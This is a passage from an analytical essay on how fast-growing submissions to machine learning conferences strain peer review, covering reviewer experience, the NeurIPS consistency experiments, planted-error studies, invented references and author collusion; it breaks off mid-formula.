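These minimums can't supply all the reviews. A paper that contributes one reviewer, who must write three reviews, is almost one short of the 3.9 it needs. If a professor is the only qualified author on ten papers, those papers need 39 reviews, but the professor has to write only six. ICLR must therefore have assigned many people more than the minimum, found volunteers or given papers fewer reviews.

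The conference hasn't yet made public which of these it did, so neither a load of 12 nor a pool of 52,000 is confirmed. It published its 2026 figures only after making its decisions, and it plans to announce its 2027 decisions on December 16. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of how far reviewers repeat one another's criticisms, compares sets of three reviews from the 2027 round, so at least some papers received three.

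ACL Rolling Review disclosed that its organisers had considered giving every qualified author the same heavier load, but instead required authors with several submissions to review more and lowered the qualifications for reviewers. The organisers acknowledged that this might harm review quality.

### Why submissions are growing

One cause is that more people do machine learning research. The ICLR chairs noted that much of the growth predates capable AI tools, and the NeurIPS chairs describe researchers joining from fields as different as statistical physics and psychology. Counts of individual authors would help separate this cause from higher output per person. ICML 2026 had 76,159 authors, about three per paper, and AAAI had 75,000, or 2.6 per paper, but one year of data from each conference can't show a trend. If a conference published these counts every year, a falling ratio would suggest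 that each person was submitting more papers, unless teams had become smaller.

Career pressure affects how many papers researchers make from the same work. The ICLR chairs write that competition for jobs pushes both established researchers and newcomers to produce more. Agarwal and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", many papers with small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI makes the problem worse. Neither group gives a count. Competition for jobs long predates the recent surge, so it is more useful for explaining what researchers do with better tools than for explaining the surge itself. In its call for papers, ICLR asks veterans to attempt something more ambitious than the kind of project they would have submitted five years ago and can now perhaps finish in half the time. A researcher who needs a longer list of publications has a reason to finish two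 such projects instead.

Rejected papers add to demand because their authors usually try again. Let N be the number of new papers in each round, a the share of submissions accepted and r the share of the rest that authors resubmit to the next round. Once the flow has settled, total submissions S satisfy

S = N + r(1 − a)S, so S = N / (1 − r(1 − a)).

ICLR accepted 5,355 of its 19,525 submissions for 2026, or 27%. At that acceptance rate, a new paper is submitted 1.6 times on average if authors resubmit half of the papers that aren't accepted, and 2.4 times if they resubmit 80%. With 3.9 reviews per submission, that is about six to nine reviews for each new paper.

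A temporary surge in submissions therefore adds to reviewers' workload in later rounds too. If authors resubmit half of their unsuccessful papers, 10,000 extra new papers in one round add about 3,600 submissions to the next and 1,300 to the one after that, for a total of almost 15,700 across all rounds. The formula treats the field's conferences as one sequence of rounds and assumes that a resubmitted paper has the same chance of acceptance as a new one, although improved papers will do better and hopeless ones worse.

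Resubmissions add to the total, but if the acceptance rate (a) and the share of rejected papers that are resubmitted (r) stay constant, total submissions eventually grow at the same rate as new papers. The number of submissions per paper rises only if conferences become stricter or authors more persistent. The acceptance rate at NeurIPS in 2025 was 24.5%, which its chairs call on par with earlier years, so there is little sign that conferences are becoming stricter. Careless reviewing could make authors more persistent. The ICLR chairs mention junior researchers who are resubmitting a backlog of good papers because of poor reviews in earlier rounds, and each resubmission requires more reviews.

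The retrospectives from ICLR and NeurIPS don't report how many submissions had previously been rejected by or withdrawn from other conferences, but the published counts give a rough upper limit on how many went from ICML to ICLR. ICML's 2026 round ended with 18,109 papers rejected or withdrawn. Even if all of these had gone straight to ICLR 2027, they would have made up less than a third of its reported 55,972 submissions. Rejections from NeurIPS and other conferences could have added more.

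The most useful evidence on papers written with AI is an analysis of ICLR 2026 by Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), Pangram classified more than half of the text as AI-written in 9% of papers, and classified 61% of papers as mostly or entirely human-written. ICLR received 7,922 more submissions than the previous year, so even if none of the roughly 1,750 papers in that 9% would have existed without AI, they would account for only 22% of the increase.

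That calculation is based on who wrote the text, so it leaves out papers whose authors used AI to write code and run experiments but described the results themselves, and it counts papers whose authors used AI only to rewrite their prose. AI could therefore have caused much more than 22% of the growth, or less than that. *Winning Reviews* is right that ICLR's submission counts alone don't show that automation caused the increase.

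Organisers and editors disagree about how many submissions are worthless. The ICLR chairs say that many submissions without a qualified reviewer clearly involve low-quality or AI-generated content. When ten papers were about to be desk-rejected at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal in the same field, an editor-in-chief offered to talk with their authors. TMLR reports that most could not answer basic or technical questions about their submissions. Those ten papers were already suspect, so they don't show how common such papers are. ACL Rolling Review's organisers, by contrast, describe their problem as too many "good-faith, properly formatted research papers".

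Nobody has worked out how much each of these causes contributed to the growth, but the timing gives some guidance. A larger field is a good explanation for the average growth of 13% a year at NeurIPS from 2020 to 2024, but the number of trained researchers can't nearly triple in a year. If the ICLR 2027 figure is even roughly right, most of that increase probably came from existing researchers producing more and from newcomers who could not have written a plausible paper before, with AI tools helping both. Resubmissions would have added to it. This kind of growth is the hardest for reciprocal reviewing to absorb, because it adds papers without adding qualified reviewers.

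## Less experienced reviewers and the quality of decisions

ACL Rolling Review lowered its requirements for reviewers in 2026 because it needed more reviewers. Other conferences end up with less experienced reviewers without changing their rules, because many people in a fast-growing field are new.

Suppose that a field grows by a fraction g each year, that nobody leaves, and that a newcomer needs t years to become an experienced reviewer. Today's experienced reviewers are then the people who were already in the field t years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of (1 + g)^t:

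experienced share = 1 / (1 + g)^t

With t = 4, roughly the length of a doctorate, about 52% of researchers would be experienced if their number grew by 18% a year, the average growth rate of NeurIPS submissions from 2020 to 2025. If their number grew for four years at 68%, the growth rate of ICLR submissions in 2026, the experienced share would be about 13%. If chairs picked three reviewers at random for each paper, 11% of papers would get no experienced reviewer in the slower-growing field, compared with about two-thirds in the faster-growing one.

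This is an illustration, not an estimate for either conference. It uses submissions in place of people, although ICLR's list of reviewers grew much more slowly than its submissions that year. It also ignores departures. If 5% of researchers left each year and enough newcomers arrived to keep growth at 18%, the experienced share would be 42% instead of 52%. The share could also be higher than the illustration suggests, because chairs can invite experienced people first and some newcomers to machine learning have reviewed for years in another field.

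The formula also implies that the experienced share stays constant when the growth rate is constant, and falls only when growth speeds up. Steady growth is therefore no reason to expect reviewing to get worse every year.

For 2025, the NeurIPS chairs had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, so more area chairs were doing the job for the first time. The NeurIPS chairs say that recruiting on this scale makes the process noisier. They also say that even veteran reviewers struggle with some new topics because the community of experts is still forming.

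The ICLR chairs worry that researchers just starting their careers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design or know whether a finding is new. A researcher interviewed for *Beyond Detection* (2026), a study of AI use in peer review, said that first-year doctoral students had reviewed before, but usually under guidance. These worries are reasonable, and several groups have tested whether junior reviewers do worse.

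### Whether junior reviewers write worse reviews

The most detailed test took place at ICML 2020. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, wrote to master's students and junior doctoral students at five leading American universities. They asked each volunteer to review one of 19 manuscripts that had no public reviews, and 134 of the 187 who received one handed in a review. The organisers judged these reviews with help from most of the manuscripts' authors, and invited the 52 students who wrote the best ones to review for ICML. Only 12% of the 52 met ICML's usual requirements for self-nominated reviewers, which were two papers at leading venues and some earlier reviewing.

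Each student then reviewed three ICML papers, joining three regular reviewers on each paper. A senior researcher answered their questions, and the organisers sent them examples and extra reminders. The organisers also asked for corrections when they noticed common problems, such as reviews that discussed the authors instead of the paper.

Area chairs rated each review from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations) without knowing which reviewers belonged to the experiment. The students averaged 2.26, while the 3,012 regular reviewers averaged 2.08. Regular reviewers from the students' five universities averaged 2.11, so a difference in universities doesn't explain the students' higher ratings. The students' reviews were also two-thirds longer, and 61% of them changed after the authors replied, compared with 43% of the regular reviewers' reviews.

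However, the students had several advantages. They had passed a test that 61% of test-takers failed. They had three papers each, while regular reviewers had 5.4 on average, and the students' papers matched their interests better. They may also have tried harder because it was their first time. Stelmakh and colleagues note that at NeurIPS 2020, too, first-time reviewers received slightly better ratings than people who had reviewed for major conferences before.

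The length of the students' reviews may also have impressed the area chairs. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, a randomised trial, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) lengthened reviews without adding useful information and measured whether readers rated them higher. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial as evidence that padding misleads human judges.

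Conferences that need thousands of reviewers can't choose them this carefully. The people they add probably have more in common with ICML's self-nominated reviewers than with the 52 students. Area chairs gave the self-nominated group an average of 2.02, slightly below the 2.11 they gave invited reviewers. At NeurIPS 2020, reviewers recruited from among the authors also did only slightly worse than invited ones. Ordinary recruitment therefore seems to lower review quality a little, at least as area chairs see it.

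Selection and mentoring more than made up for that loss in a small group of 52 students, but the experiment can't separate their effects because all of the students were both selected and mentored. Mentoring the whole group took only about half as much work as one area chair does. Selection is harder to scale up, because someone competent has to judge every trial review. Stelmakh and colleagues think their procedure could supply several hundred reviewers, and they see novices as supplementing experienced reviewers, not replacing them.

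### What journals found about age and experience

Journal studies have more often favoured younger reviewers. Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rate every review on a five-point scale. Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch studied nearly 15,000 of these ratings, covering 1,500 reviewers from 1994 to 2008 (Davis, 2011, *That Certain Age*). Scores declined over time for 92% of reviewers, and the average decline was 0.04 points a year. The analysis allowed for differences in how strictly editors rated, according to Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review*.

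The journal's average quality score held steady because new recruits scored higher than the reviewers who left the pool. A reviewer's loss of 0.04 points a year is hard to notice, but it adds up to 0.4 points over a decade. Callaham and McCulloch suggest that reviewers lose motivation as other duties pile up, or that their mental abilities decline. Davis finds the loss of motivation more convincing.

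*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007), an earlier study at the same journal, compared 2,856 ratings with the backgrounds of 306 reviewers. Academic rank and training in statistics did not reliably predict good reviews. In a simple comparison, reviewers within ten years of finishing their training had 1.66 times the odds of writing an acceptable review. But even predictions using all the background information were barely better than chance.

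Callaham and Tercier also summarise a 1998 study by Black and colleagues of 420 manuscripts at the medical journal *BMJ*. Reviewers under 40 wrote better reviews, as did those with training in epidemiology or statistics, but these factors explained only 2% of the variation in quality. They summarise another study, from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, in which the most prestigious reviewers wrote the smallest proportion of good reviews and refused the most invitations.

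These findings are little evidence of how well a first-year doctoral student would review. The reviewers in the 2007 study had finished their medical residency almost 16 years earlier on average, so a "young" reviewer could have been practising for a decade. The journal also stopped using people who regularly wrote poor reviews, which is harder for conferences that are short of reviewers.

Astronomers have tried using much more junior reviewers. Applicants for observing time on ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, review one another's proposals, and students can take part. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that reviews by students, postdoctoral researchers and senior scientists received similar quality ratings. But an earlier trial of the same method found that "graduate students seem to be unable to provide very useful comments", as quoted by Stelmakh and colleagues.

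*Blended PC Peer Review Model* (2025) reports that authors at MSR, a software engineering conference, rated junior committee members' reviews "good" or better 70% of the time. When the organisers asked authors to guess which review came from the junior member, only 16% were right. Authors rated just 43 of the junior members' reviews, so the result is only suggestive.

The ALMA ratings hardly changed with expertise either. Reviewers who said they had "little or no knowledge" of a topic were rated about as highly as those working in the field. Expertise may matter little for commenting on a proposal, or the ratings may not reflect it. A reader can see whether a review is detailed, polite and on time, but has to know the subject to judge whether it is right. A commenter on Davis's article pointed out that a senior researcher who correctly dismisses a hopeless paper in one line would get a poor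 score. Similarly, a review that looks helpful but misses a false proof could be rated highly.

### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

A consistency experiment avoids this problem by comparing decisions instead of the text of reviews. In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees judge the same 170 papers, about a tenth of the submissions. They split the reviewers into two groups at random and divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered the whole field. Each committee assigned every paper an area chair and at least three reviewers. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

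The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They also chose a tenth of the papers at random, but put together a separate pair of committees for each one. Reviewers and area chairs didn't know that a second copy existed, but the authors did, and the chairs asked them to answer the two sets of reviews independently. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analyses the 882 papers that were still under review when authors received their first reviews.

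| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
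| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In both years, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first one accepted. Leike cites the 77% agreement from the 2021 experiment as evidence that reviewing works. Although submissions grew more than fivefold between the experiments, Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that the process had become noisier.

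The lower disagreement rate in 2021 isn't a real improvement, though. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their first reviews, and the analysis counts each of these as an agreement. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and finds 203 disagreements among the other 764 papers, or 26.6%. The committees in both years accepted 26.2% of the papers they decided on, so 26.6% is easier to compare with the 25.9% disagreement rate in 2014. But the withdrawn papers were probably weak ones that both committees would have rejected. A fair figure for 2021 is between 23.0% and 26.6%, and neither would be a large change from 2014.

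A moderate change could have gone unnoticed because the 2014 experiment was small. If 26.6% is the right figure for 2021, the 95% confidence interval for the change since 2014 runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 8. Submissions grew by about 27% a year between the experiments, but Cortes and Lawrence say that the conference had already been growing significantly since around 2010. By the dilution formula, the mix of new and experienced reviewers may therefore have been similar in both years. If so, the comparison shows that a bigger conference isn't necessarily noisier, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when growth suddenly speeds up.

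Much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from differences of opinion that experience might not remove. Cortes and Lawrence treat each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general strictness, and that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they remove strictness, the variance is 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for personal opinion, so about half of the remaining variation is subjective.

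That is probably an underestimate. Cortes and Lawrence compare the observed correlation of 0.55 between committees with the 0.50 that their model implies, but 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviewers. Averages of three reviewers should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, which is much higher than the observed 0.55. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers of the same paper influence one another, so their scores agree more than their independent judgements of its quality would.

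The 2021 chairs asked area chairs about the papers on which the committees had disagreed, and got answers for 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Better reviewers could prevent this kind of disagreement, but the survey doesn't show how often it happened.

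If a conference rejected more papers to cope with growth, its decisions would depend more on luck. Had NeurIPS accepted only the papers that committees picked for talks and other special attention, one committee would have accepted 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, with only three in common.

Agreement between committees also doesn't prove that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would be perfectly consistent. Both committees in these experiments came from the same pool of reviewers. If nobody in that pool could check a certain kind of proof, both committees would accept false proofs of that kind, and their decisions would count as consistent. So consistency experiments can detect random errors that inexperienced reviewers make, but not errors they all share.

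Cortes and Lawrence checked the 2014 NeurIPS reviewers' scores against an outside measure, the papers' citations seven years later. Scores correlated significantly with citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a flawed measure of merit, but the result suggests that reviewers are more useful for filtering out weak papers than for ranking the best ones.

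### Estimates for later years

Nobody has repeated the experiment since 2021, so later figures come from models and indirect measures. Huang modeled public scores for 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. The model estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects the papers and how much the reviewers. It then simulates two committees for each paper, applies a decision rule based on ICLR's real decisions, and counts how often the committees disagree.

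The estimated disagreement stayed between 20% and 25% while ICLR submissions grew about 24-fold. There was no statistically significant trend, partly because ICLR went from three reviews per paper to four in 2021. With the number of reviewers held at two, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. But about two-thirds of that rise came from authors withdrawing more weak papers, which left papers that were harder to decide on. When Huang included the withdrawn papers, the remaining rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

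More reviews per paper can therefore compensate for noisier reviewers, but they take more of reviewers' scarce time. Huang estimates disagreement for 2025 at 30% with two reviewers, 27% with three and 24% with four. Cutting the number of reviewers from four to three would raise disagreement by about as much as four years of the upward trend with two reviewers.

Huang's model could also miss a real deterioration. With four reviewers, it gives a disagreement rate of 21.9% for conditions like those in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, well below the actual 26.6%. When Huang made the simulated reviewers roughly twice as noisy, the rate rose to 25.6%, within the experiment's margin of error. The comparison can't rule out reviewers who are much less consistent than the model assumes, though it can rule out much more consistent ones.

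Overloaded area chairs may even make decisions look more consistent. *Paper Copilot* (2025) finds that decisions on ICLR papers became harder to predict from the papers' average scores as the conference grew, then much easier in 2025. It attributes the 2025 change to area chairs relying more on average scores under the pressure of submissions. If that is right, two committees would agree more often because their area chairs were exercising less judgement. The NeurIPS chairs, by contrast, say that in 2025 they often sided with area chairs who defended a paper against its reviewers.

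The reviews themselves don't show a clear decline either. Kuznetsov and colleagues analysed samples of up to 1,000 reviews from each round of ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, combining six measures that included a review's length, its requests to the authors and its references to specific parts of the paper. Neither the median quality nor the quality of the worst tenth declined consistently.

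These measures agreed fairly well with human ratings, but they don't show whether a reviewer's criticisms are correct. Also, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review mainly publish reviews of accepted papers, which may be better than average.

Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that reviewing could seem to be getting worse even if average quality hasn't changed. Huang's data contain about 1,500 ICLR reviews for 2017 and 46,700 for 2025. If a tenth of the reviews were bad in both years, the number of bad reviews would have risen from about 150 to 4,670, and many more authors would have received one.

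Individual reviewers often disagree. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences from 2017 to 2025. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer had the same preference 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 61% figure pools all the years, so it can't show whether agreement has changed.

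Conference decisions are therefore very noisy, but there is little evidence that growth made them so. In 2014, when NeurIPS received fewer than 1,700 submissions, about half of the accepted papers already depended on which committee reviewed them. The results up to 2025 don't support the premise that quality falls before volume does, at least when quality means agreement between committees. They don't cover 2026 and 2027, when submissions began to grow much faster than the supply of reviewers. Another consistency experiment could measure the effect directly, but it would also need scarce reviewers. The 2021 experiment added about 10% to the program committee's work.

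## What hurried reviewers miss and how authors adapt

Two committees can agree about a paper because both missed the same mistake. Researchers can detect such misses by planting errors in a manuscript and checking which ones reviewers find. In controlled trials, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research done by AI agents.

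### Planted errors

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented drug trial with ten major errors (*Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, 1998). On average, the reviewers missed about two-thirds of the errors, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed this average. One group didn't know it was in a study and did about as well as the others.

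Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ* three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers who did not reject a paper reported fewer errors than those who did, so the counts can't be low mainly because reviewers stopped listing errors after finding a fatal one, though some may have done so. The error they caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning that patients weren't assigned to treatments by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

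Schroter and colleagues had also randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and found that training helped only slightly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reviewed ten trials, only one of which measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Even this small gain may not last, since ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on peer review, notes in its summary of the *BMJ* trial that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. The students in the ICML experiment earned good ratings after selection and mentoring, but nobody counted the errors they missed.

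Several reviewers together find more errors than one reviewer alone. If every major error were equally easy to find, and each reviewer had the 29% chance of finding it implied by the first *BMJ* paper, three reviewers working separately would find 64% of the errors (1 − 0.71³), and two would find 49%. Two trained reviewers who each found 3.25 of nine errors would together find 59%, fewer than three untrained ones. The real figures are probably lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors.

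These studies show that individual reviewers, at least in medicine, already missed most major errors without being rushed. They can't show how much harm hurry does, because none of them varied how much time reviewers had and all took place long before the recent surge in submissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, has since applied the same design to AI tools. The best tool caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, though these were different errors and may have been easier to find.

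### Quicker ways to judge a paper

A reviewer who has no time to check a paper's claims can still judge it by things that are easier to see, such as who wrote it. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of the author's name, using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

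The invitations to these three groups named no author, so Smith's fame can't have attracted friendlier reviewers. Huber and colleagues did name the author in invitations to two further groups. Of the people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The same manuscript therefore attracts more reviewers and gets better verdicts when its author is famous.

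The trial by Godlee and colleagues fits this result. Reviewers who knew the authors' names were more likely to recommend rejection than those who didn't, although the difference was borderline significant. They found no more weaknesses, so knowing the names seems to have affected their recommendations but not how thoroughly they checked the paper. Machine learning conferences largely prevent this shortcut by hiding authors' names, but ICLR lets authors post the same paper publicly under their names while it is under review.

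Good writing is another quick signal of quality. It used to take effort, so a well-written paper was some evidence of careful authors, but language models can now make almost any paper read well. The closest experiment, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), tested researchers as authors rather than as reviewers. It asked them to edit abstracts without telling them whether a person or an AI system had written the text. They considered the AI-written abstracts closer to ready for submission, and less experienced researchers in particular mistook fluency for quality. If inexperienced reviewers make the same mistake, recruiting more of them will also make polished writing more useful to authors.

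Length can mislead experienced reviewers too. For the randomised trial in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg and colleagues padded ten NeurIPS 2022 reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. Then 458 people who had reviewed or served as area chairs at the conference each rated either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Of the individual criteria, coverage rose the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, even though the padding covered nothing new.

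The trial shows that people who review for a leading conference can mistake length for substance in a technical text, though it doesn't show that longer papers get better scores, because it tested reviews. Padding also makes careless reviewing harder to detect, since a chair who looks for short reviews will miss the padded ones. Authors are also unreliable judges of reviews. After Goldberg and colleagues controlled for length and quality, authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their papers 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended acceptance.

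Machine learning reviewers can also reject a paper because it leaves out a benchmark, a standard test on which researchers compare systems. A reviewer can notice a missing benchmark in the results table without understanding the method, and authors find the objection hard to refute because one more test would nearly always be informative. The objection is sometimes right, but no experiment appears to have tested how often reviewers use it in place of a proper reading. *Emerging trends in peer review*, a survey, describes the nearest evidence, two experiments in which reviewers preferred papers with positive results to papers with negative or mixed ones, although the methods were identical. Those reviewers let the results influence their judgement of the whole paper, and results are much quicker to read than methods.

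### Invented references

Reviewers have recently missed references to publications that don't exist, an error that takes little expertise to confirm. Language models sometimes invent these references, and some authors submit them without checking the text.

The chairs of ICLR 2026 used a program to extract references from submissions and search for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs checked them again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The chairs desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed made-up reference and gave authors a way to appeal.

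Checking whether references are real takes time, even with software. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 were invented.

Reviewers have missed many invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) cites an analysis that found them in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, about 1%. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (*HalluCitation Matters*, 2026) searched the 2024 and 2025 papers of three language technology conferences and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of these came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

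An invented reference in an accepted paper shows that either nobody looked it up or nobody thought it mattered enough to reject the paper. It doesn't show that the reviewers also skipped the proofs and experiments, because few venues have ever expected reviewers to look up every reference. *Compound Deception* also reports that reviewers gave 8 out of 10 to some ICLR 2026 submissions with invented references. This is more worrying, but the experiments in those papers could still be sound.

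These counts can't give a detection rate like the one from the *BMJ*, because nobody knows how many invented references reviewers caught in papers that were then rejected. At SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, confirmed invented references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. This rise doesn't show that reviewers became less careful, because more authors using language models would be enough to explain it.

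### Placeholder results

Some authors have submitted papers whose text shows that some results are missing or hypothetical. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contain placeholders or describe some of their numbers as provisional. One has a table with the note "All numerical results are hypothetical and must be replaced with actual experimental results." Another has an abstract with a gap where the main findings should be. Shah, a computer scientist who also worked on the padding trial, found the papers with an automated search and excluded many ambiguous matches by hand.

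Some of the 20 cases are milder than others. Two papers include a note that "TBD" marks a pending result, but Shah couldn't find a TBD in either. Shah also cautions that the statements don't establish whether the authors ran the experiments, used AI or meant to deceive anyone. If ICLR really received 55,972 submissions, the 20 papers are about one in 2,800. However, a search for particular phrases will miss authors who deleted the note and kept the invented numbers.

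Shah's list is evidence about authors but not about reviewers, because it came out on October 20, before ICLR had released any reviews. The papers could still work as an accidental planted-error study, since ICLR makes its reviews public and anyone can check whether they mention the placeholders. This would be an easy test for reviewers, who would only have to read a caption. But Shah had told the organisers about the papers, so they may have removed some or warned the reviewers, which would make reviewers look more careful than they were.

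### More submissions and more pressure

When decisions depend partly on luck, authors can gain by trying again. In the 2021 NeurIPS consistency experiment, a paper had on average a 23% chance of acceptance by one committee, but a 34% chance of acceptance by at least one of two. Some authors may have sought this second chance within a single round. In a post about AI-written papers, ICLR (2025) described possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper, which language models make easier to produce.

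Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model how authors decide whether to try a prestigious journal. Each author has a rough idea of how good their own paper is, and submits it if

v × a ≥ c,

where a is the chance of acceptance, v is the value of being accepted and c is the cost of submitting. If acceptance is worth five times the cost, authors submit whenever they have at least a 20% chance. Less accurate reviewing improves the chances of weaker papers, so more of their authors submit.

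Solving the model's equations shows how large this effect is. Suppose a journal publishes a fifth of all papers and authors value acceptance at five times its cost. If the typical error in a review score doubles from one standard deviation of paper quality to two, as in one of Bergstrom and Gross's examples, the share of authors who submit rises from just over half to about two-thirds. Reviewers then have a fifth more papers to read, so editors have to use less accurate reviewers or ask more of the good ones. Accuracy falls again and submissions rise further, in the self-reinforcing dip that Hullman warned about.

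The loop can start with a surge in submissions or a drop in accuracy, but it continues only if extra work makes reviewers less accurate. The two NeurIPS consistency experiments showed no clear sign of that up to 2021.

Resubmissions strain reviewers more than growth in the number of researchers does. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated a research community with language models. When only the population grew, the number of reviews per active reviewer was still close to its baseline after ten years, because the newcomers also reviewed. When the population grew and authors also resubmitted rejected papers, submissions rose by more than the two separate effects added together.

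Authors can also pressure reviewers into raising scores. At NeurIPS in 2025, some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. The NeurIPS chairs called this a new source of noise and attributed it to fatigue, as authors argue with reviewers more than they used to. The chairs didn't say how often it happened, and public scores can't show this because they don't include the reason for a change. ICLR's guidelines for 2027 limit the length of each comment but not the number of comments, so a persistent author can keep replying.

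Anonymity normally keeps this pressure within the discussion page. On November 27, 2025, ICLR learned of a flaw in its reviewing website, OpenReview, that could reveal the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone had used it to collect and publish many of the names. According to ICLR's retrospective, reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed immediately, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The chairs restored all scores to their pre-discussion values, stopped the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair. Many of the culprits came from outside the ICLR community, so the incident is weaker evidence about ordinary authors than it first seems. Still, the chairs banned the community members they found responsible and rejected their papers.

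### Agreements between authors

Authors who review for the same conference can also trade favours. Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and a matching program uses the bids to assign papers. Two authors who bid for each other's papers are more likely to be assigned them, and can then exchange high scores.

The organisers of AAAI's 2027 conference received reports, with supporting evidence, that people might be arranging such pacts on other websites. They barred the matching program from assigning two authors to review each other as a result of mutual bids. Other pairs can arise innocently when a narrow topic has few experts, so the program tries to avoid them but can still allow them. The organisers planned to audit reviews from any remaining pairs for unusual or unsupported scores. Penalties range from desk rejection to bans of several years.

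These measures target pairs. The ban on mutual bids would not stop three authors who agreed that each would favour the next, because no two of them would be reviewing each other. In 2025, NeurIPS relied less on all bids because of concern about collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts. Its chairs say this probably made the matching noisier in other ways. Bids also show who knows and cares about a topic, so preventing collusion can mean a conference makes less use of its reviewers' expertise. Neither conference has published a count of pacts, so it isn't clear whether they affect many decisions.

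### Writing for the reviewer

Most authors probably don't collude or harass anyone, but they do learn what reviewers ask for. If reviewers keep asking for another benchmark, authors add one before submitting. This can improve a paper, as when authors add a statistical test they should have run anyway. It does harm when reviewers check things that have little to do with the work's value. Economists have argued that employees similarly neglect the parts of their job that nobody measures, and AI researchers have a similar worry about language models trained on human approval.

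*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* expects such papers to become "increasingly defensive", with answers to familiar objections and plenty of recognisable experimental detail, while authors avoid questions whose importance is hard to show in advance. Its model gives authors a choice between safe work aimed at acceptance and exploratory work, and gives reviewers a choice between careful assessment and quick signals of merit. Let y be the share of reviews that rely on quick signals. An author's gain from choosing safe work is then

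gain = extra cost of exploratory work + B × (difference in acceptance rate),

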